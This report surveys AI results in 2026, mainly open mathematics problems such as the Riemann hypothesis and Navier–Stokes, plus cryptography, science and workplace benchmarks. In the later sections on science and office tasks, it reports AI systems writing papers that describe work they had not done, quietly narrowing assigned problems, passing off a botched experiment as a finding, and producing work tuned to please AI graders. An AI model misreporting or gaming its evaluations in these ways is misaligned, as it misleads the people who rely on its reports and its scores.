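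Deadlines can also make work impractical, even with unlimited money. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. A company can't always save that time by adding people, because each of them would first have to learn about the problem.

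AI can also let people do work they lack the skill to do themselves. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on servers used Claude to build a complicated user interface, and said they could not have done it alone. The company's designers could have built it, so the example does not show AI doing something that no human could.

Even for the most impressive results, nothing suggests that people could not eventually have made Anthropic's test program 52 times faster or closed the gap in its research problem. Like the 800 fixes, these results show AI doing work that was impractical for people, but not beyond human ability in principle. Measuring speedups can't show that AI has done something people never could, because a speedup compares the time a job takes with AI to the time people would need without it, and no such time exists for a job people could never finish.

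## Open problems in mathematics solved by AI

Open problems test AI more directly than speedups do, because people have already tried to solve them and failed. Mathematics has the best record of such problems, and AI systems solved hundreds of them in 2026. At the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, according to Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Eleven months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

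The table lists some of the best-known problems that AI solved in 2026, alone or with people.

| Announced | Problem | Open since | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | The equations can break down |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | True |
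| November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 9/4 |

### From contest problems to research problems

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with 35 points out of 42. By the end of the year, AI had solved a few of the lesser-known problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed so many that some had attracted little serious effort, and these could stay open for decades without being very hard. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still thought AI could solve problems only up to about the difficulty of a contest problem.

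First Proof was a set of ten research problems, posed in February, that their authors had already solved. At least two had been open for years before then. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried all ten with a model still in training. The model solved two at first and, OpenAI believed, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI withdrew its claim to have solved another after experts examined the proof. People sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand unclear steps, and chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI thought a university department with the right specialists could conceivably have solved many of the problems in a week.

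In May an unreleased OpenAI model solved a problem that had been open since 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Counting pairs at a different distance in the grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. During a routine evaluation, and without human help, the model found an infinite family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

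More results followed in July, some from models that anyone could use. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in one hour, after being told to spend at least eight. The 50-year-old conjecture is that if removing a single link from a network never cuts off one part from another, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Later that month an Anthropic model, Fable, disproved the Jacobian conjecture on its own. This conjecture is, roughly, that if polynomial formulas can be reversed near every point in a certain uniform way, then other polynomial formulas reverse them everywhere. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, studied the counterexample and thought it highly unlikely that the model had found it by brute force.

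On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, including new limits on how tightly balls can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, based on the public price of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI says the model produced all the mathematical arguments, while people helped turn them into manuscripts and formal proofs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each result, which would still make the total only $20,000. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

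### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would have stopped describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. By the start of September 2026, only one of the seven had been solved.

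OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. People gave some groups of agents a version of Navier–Stokes to prove and others a version to disprove. The agents also tried easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups.

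A group of around 10,000 agents found a solution about 88 hours after the effort began. They constructed a swirl of fluid that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, even though the outside force acting on it stays smooth. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, their work would have totaled about 100 years.

The agents worked on Navier–Stokes for four days and generated about 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's best model, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. According to OpenAI, people chose the problem and managed the agents but did not supply the mathematical ideas.

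### What 372 results from 4,000 problems show

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open".

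One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Another was a faster method for multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, but neither number is well suited to this calculation. The 372 are groups of results, some of which make progress on a problem without solving it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results, and Understanding AI reports 706 significant ones. According to Hindustan Times (2026), only 127 of the solved problems came with a formal proof. Counting only those would lower the rate to 3.2%, but that is probably too strict, because a proof can be correct without being formal. OpenAI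 later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a formal proof.

The figure of 4,000 is even less informative, because OpenAI chose the problems and has not said which ones the model failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it succeeded mainly on the easier ones. Mowshowitz cites a ranking that places 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18% of the 500, twice the overall rate. But important problems aren't necessarily hard for AI, and OpenAI may have been more likely to include problems that it expected the model to solve.

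The rate also depends on how much effort went into each problem. The model had one prompt and a few hours of computing per problem, so it probably solved fewer than it could have. The three-hour average, however, covers only the successes. If the failures took just as long, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each group of results, which is still far less time than mathematicians had spent on many of these problems.

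Comparing the 9.3% with a human score would also be misleading. People score zero on these problems because OpenAI picked ones that no human had solved. AI would likewise score zero on a list of problems that people had solved and AI had not. A fairer baseline is how many of the 4,000 problems mathematicians would have solved in the same few weeks without AI. That number is probably very small, since many of the problems had been open for decades, but nobody can now test this.

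### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below a given number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below one million. There are 78,498, and the estimate is 78,627, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which for one million is 1,000.

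Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that, apart from one well-understood set, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. A zero with a larger real part would cause larger errors in the estimate of how many primes lie below a given number.

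The October release had already included a weaker result, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that OpenAI's main manuscript ruled out zeros with a real part above ⅞. The error in estimating the number of primes below *x* could then grow roughly as fast as *x*^⅞, compared with *x*^½ under the full hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the weaker result would allow an error of around 10²¹ in that count, and the full hypothesis only around 10¹².

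Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. He had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had learned the tools he thought he might need. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller result.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero that repeats ten times, there are at most ten points. Mathematicians check how often a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

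Alpöge describes his contribution in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes. He had noticed two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, one of which was already "new and shocking", and wanted to combine them. He then guided Claude to the right setting for trying this on the real problem. His timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a method related to Stepanov's, so his choice of direction seems to have depended partly on what another company's AI had just found.

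The substitute for repeated zeros was a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain replaces one repetition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the chain, although his letter says that the ideas in the toy version "led us" to it. Alpöge credits Claude with working out the chain's length. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to one million. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude had surprised him in this way tens of times.

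He says Claude far outpaced him at this stage, "near the finish line". The last entry in his 41-day timeline, on 16 November, is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a whole family of related functions.

Alpöge is the main source on how he and Claude divided the work, and he was not sure of every detail. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them might make no sense. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he acknowledged only limited mastery of some of the mathematics. He also hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Two independent groups confirmed the formal proof the next day, so its correctness doesn't depend on his memory.

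In a New York Times article reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison fits Alpöge's account, but nobody knows whether Claude needed Alpöge's guidance. Most of the October results needed only a prompt, and the proofs that came after the Riemann hypothesis suggest that Claude could sometimes manage with little guidance.

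### The two weeks after Riemann

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid with 20 rows, the full formula for each contains 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the new proofs show he was right.

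Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and produced the formal version. Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

The next day, OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply large matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* matrices, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2026 people had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's October method reduced it to 2.25, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8. In November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the company also proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The October method isn't yet faster in practice, because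 it saves steps only for enormous matrices.

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space always leaves its axis in place. An internal model found a counterexample, so the answer is no, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

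AI had not settled whether P equals NP as of 3 December, when Quanta Magazine described the question as open. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is its counterpart for arithmetic, but a proof of one doesn't give a proof of the other. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP will need new mathematical methods.

### Whether the results only recombine known ideas

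Some mathematicians think these results look more original than they are. One of the ten August results showed that some groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) are not sofic, meaning simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio was stunned at first, but he and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* credits the model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces", not a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was kinder and called the result both creative and elementary.

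The quasi-Riemann proof also introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need some. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that people had toyed with many of these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

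But combining known ideas can be very hard. 100,000 papers form about five billion pairs, and nobody can read enough papers to notice the few pairs that would solve a problem. People also count such connections as major discoveries when humans make them. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas.

The objection also seems weaker for the later results. Keating told Hindustan Times that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients" from the October one, and that it was several orders of magnitude more shocking. Root.cz reports that many of the new results in computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (many-dimensional grids of numbers). That would make AI a source of general tools as well as individual answers.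 By August, mathematicians had written at least five papers that built on the unit distance result, including one showing that another well-known conjecture is false for the real numbers.

But James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the Riemann proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Solving stated problems is also only part of mathematics. Brown said in August that OpenAI's model was not building new branches of the subject or posing interesting new conjectures, and no later result clearly shows AI doing either as well as the best mathematicians.

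### Human groundwork and who gets credit

A related complaint is that AI companies take credit for work that people had mostly done. The August result on packing balls relied on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller said OpenAI had in effect plagiarised it. The company had announced that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would update the paper. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, but that its publicity department did not care enough about accuracy.

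The Navier–Stokes result owed even more to earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most others in the field used computer simulations to look for a breakdown. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba instead combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that broke down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was too rough for the Millennium Prize rules. AI's main contribution was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

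Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had also spent about a year on the problem and, with help from several companies' models, had solved a closely related one by 22 August. Rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI's effort. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair had done using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

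Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so a proof still counts if others laid the groundwork. Failing to cite that work is a fault in the paper but doesn't invalidate the argument. The groundwork does affect what we can conclude about human limits from the result. If people had reduced Navier–Stokes to a single missing step, they were probably closer to solving it than its 90-year history suggests. Martínez-Zoroa said, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

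New proofs may already be relying more on earlier AI results. Alpöge's proof draws on work going back to Stepanov in 1969, and also on an AI result that was six weeks old. As AI produces more of the recent literature, the human work that new proofs depend on will probably be older and older.

### Whether people would have got there anyway

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, a draft of another proof appeared that was produced without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years on proving a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that covers more functions than Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). He wrote that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been checking it for months and that it was looking good so far. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to finish it.

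Masullo had avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Conrad considered the proof credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

The 940-page draft is clearly unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports a note on page 522 reminding the author to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Vakil added these problems to his post without taking a position on whether the strategy works.

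If Masullo's approach is sound, one determined person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI may have done it only a year or two sooner. If it isn't, his is one of many failed attempts. Even if someone repairs his draft, it will be hard to tell whether people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, because anyone working on it now knows that the hypothesis is true and can use AI to look for mistakes. It is also no longer possible to find out how long people would have needed to solve Navier–Stokes without AI.

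The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist shows more clearly what people had missed. These would be zeros, with real parts very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out before OpenAI's October release did so. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people using AI then simplified the argument so much that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages of more elementary mathematics. A person could surely have found that short argument, but specialists hadn't. Andrew Granville, who had tried to prove the result himself, said it was quite emotional for him because "it's what I really tried to do".

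People probably would have solved at least some of these problems eventually, but it could have taken anywhere from a year to a century, depending on the problem. The Landau–Siegel proof shows that good mathematicians can miss even a short argument for decades.

### New to people, or beyond them

All of these problems except those in First Proof were previously unsolved, and people had tried many of them for decades. Formal proofs leave little doubt that the most famous answers are correct. The record strongly supports the claim that AI can solve problems of this kind, and none of the three objections changes that.

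There is also good evidence that AI can do mathematics that is out of practical reach for people, though it comes more from the number of results than from any single one. People might have solved any given problem in the October release with enough time, but there were far too few specialists to solve hundreds of them in a few weeks at any price.

In two of the November results, AI also proved limits that apply to every solver, human or AI. No future AI, however intelligent, can multiply large matrices with an exponent below 9/4, or calculate the permanent of every large matrix in a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

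No problem that AI is recorded as solving has been shown to be beyond human ability in principle. When people have unpacked AI's proofs, they have found arguments they could follow and often simplify. The Riemann proof is the most likely exception, because its first version had 17 million lines of code. At one line a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 142 years to read it. But Datta reports that a team soon reduced it to about 76,000 lines, or about eight months' reading at the same pace. Being able to read a proof doesn't show that people could have found it, but it makes it much harder to argue that they never could have.

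## Results outside mathematics, and where people still do better

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because the problems are already stated, a computer can check the proofs, and nobody has to wait for an experiment. Cryptography and software security share most of these advantages, and AI has found things in both fields that experts had missed.

### Cryptography and software flaws

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help protect much of the internet's traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate the curves but never explained where it got the seeds. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds and kept ones that produced curves it could break.

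*Claude разгадал 25-летнюю загадку АНБ* (2026) describes the search for an explanation. The cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote up the history in 2015, and another specialist spent years on the question and requested government records. The main lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had provided the seeds. He remembered making them by hashing a joke phrase, which means scrambling it into a number that is hard to turn back into text. After Solinas died, Valsorda offered $12,288 in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to anyone who could crack the hashes, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

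In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without mentioning the phrase. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) explains that the model guessed the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and compared 34 possibilities with the published seeds. In several seeds, some binary digits were always zero, as they would be with the lrand48 generator. The odds of that happening by chance were 1 in 5,810. The model then ran the generator backwards and recovered ten starting values, all of which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The model took less than half an hour, and Valsorda confirmed the answer.

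A seed taken from a clock leaves much less room for a backdoor, although the origin of one other seed is still unknown. Any good cryptographer could have tried the same approach, so people were capable of solving the problem even though none had. Cryptographers may have missed the answer because they were looking for a phrase, based on Solinas's story.

Claude has also found new weaknesses in cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that experts had reviewed both algorithms for years, that each attack cost about $100,000 to find, and that the HAWK attack took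 60 hours and halved the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

In early December, eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the situation was still unclear, but warned that AI will break things in ways people have not considered.

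In ordinary software, the number of flaws AI has found is more remarkable than any single flaw. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already noted a spike in disclosed flaws after the release of Claude Mythos. Human researchers find flaws like these too, so these results are mainly evidence that AI can do more searching than anyone would pay people to do.

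### Physics, biology and medicine

The clearest results in physics are theoretical. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). One concerns the temperature at which a black hole becomes more stable than hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space. All three results are close to mathematics, so they don't show that AI would be as good at discoveries that depend on new experiments.

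In biology, researchers have to make a design and test it to find out whether it works. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI had a laboratory test 322 proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design, and 35 of them (about 11%) attached to their targets. If every design had the same independent chance, a laboratory would need to test about 26 to be 95% sure of finding at least one that worked. That success rate could be very useful, but without results from human designers or specialised software on the same targets, it isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 does better than either.

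Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a capsid, the protein shell that can carry a gene therapy into cells. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it tried. AlphaFold had made similar predictions routine for single proteins, but here a general-purpose model came up with the method.

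AI does less well when it has to carry out a whole study. Edison Scientific asked 13 models to repeat analyses from published computational biology research and compared their results with the originals. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored an average of 0.48 out of 1. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

Open problems are harder still. Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. They produced 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions set for it. Of these, 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. Extra time did not seem to help. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, typically took 1.3 hours, while a much weaker one averaged 19.5 hours.

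GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so its first place is hard to trust. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. But bias toward its own work would probably have led it to pass too many papers, so the overall failure is more believable than the ranking.

In a 2025 medical comparison using 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a Microsoft system made the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the cases were unusually hard and that the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. A specialist with normal resources would presumably have done better. Treating a patient also involves more than diagnosing a written case.

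### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks from Epoch's everyday work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders compared each result with a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. In the October round, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

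Epoch AI published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's did not rise.

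A model can score 82% and still leave nearly every task unfinished. If a task has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. To complete half of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement almost 97% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would be less extreme. Someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

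Many of the mistakes were failures of judgement. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person could make the same error, but a careful researcher would probably become suspicious when so many answers were missing.

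No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready, even as staff hand over more of their jobs. Two Claude models had also reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

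### Long office projects

Other tests of long professional tasks give very different scores, largely because they count success differently.

Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 tasks that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, an agent has to find doors and windows that don't match between the floor plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, which measures whether a client would accept AI's work on real freelance projects. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a test of long assignments in eleven valuable fields, such as chip design and law. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers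 a set of 91 tasks, and The College Fix's *Far from human level* covers Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500.

| Test | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MKA | Share of the harder requirements met | 56.6% (Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as a professional did them | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPx | Tasks completed, averaged over three attempts | 12% (early November) |
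| The 91-task set | Tasks solved in full | 3% (Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks completed in the hardest tier | 0% (Fable 5 and others) |

Several of these results are for Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, and the scores have been rising. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Safety filters also lowered some models' results on GDPx in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

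Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, and filters don't explain those scores. One finance task involves a fictional deal in which a fund buys most of a snack company for $880 million. The facts are spread across about 2,000 files, so the model has to work out which ones matter before it can start the analysis. The Decoder reports that weaker models tend to overlook whole files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only appear when several sources are combined, and a busy reviewer could easily miss those details too.

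Which model is best also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but finds it poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's graders put it well behind Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't tell what the user wants. He adds that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will like, which may partly explain why it does worse when people do the grading.

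Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick asked the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. That is a lot of competent work from one request, but we can't tell whether the model chose a good business without seeing sales.

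### Robots

AI controls robots best in familiar surroundings. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate would mean about 40 mistakes in every 1,000 parts, so a factory still needs a way to catch them. Homes are much less predictable, and Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

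General-purpose models are improving quickly at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also got better at physical tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. But a simulation can repeat a task thousands of times without breaking anything, so a high score may overstate how well a robot would do in a real kitchen.

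### Why AI is so uneven

AI does best where a computer can recognise a right answer, because developers can then train models by trial and error, and users can have a finished model try repeatedly until an answer passes the check. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. That is very useful when a computer can pick out the right answer, as it could with the curve seeds, but less useful for a task like writing a good article, where an editor may have to read all 300 attempts.

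Developers can also improve AI more easily at tasks they can measure, and they have more reason to improve it at work that pays well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the US has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, compared with 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying these figures gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. AI might therefore be worse at writing partly because companies have put less effort into it.

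**Physical time.** An experiment that takes three weeks to run takes three weeks however clever its designer is, so faster planning can save only a little of the total time (Amdahl's law). Laboratories can run many experiments at once, as with the 322 proteins, but not when each one depends on the result of the last. Mollick's business is also limited by time, because it needs a year of sales.

**Unwritten knowledge.** Models learn mostly from text, and much of what people know at work is not written down. An experienced employee knows which colleague to ask, which figures are unreliable and what a particular client dislikes. New employees learn this within months, but models seem much worse at learning from little experience. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on at least a thousand times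 as many. In July, Epoch AI found that models struggled to improve at a complicated board game by playing it.

People still do better at choosing the goal. Most research and business doesn't start with a precise question that others have already judged worth answering, as work on a famous open problem does. Somebody has to decide what to work on and notice when the original question was a bad one. In 21 of the Carnegie Mellon papers, the AI system narrowed the problem it had been asked to solve without saying so.

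Most jobs combine these difficulties in different ways. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Work | Can a computer check it? | Does it need physical tests? | Is the knowledge written down? | Is the goal fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
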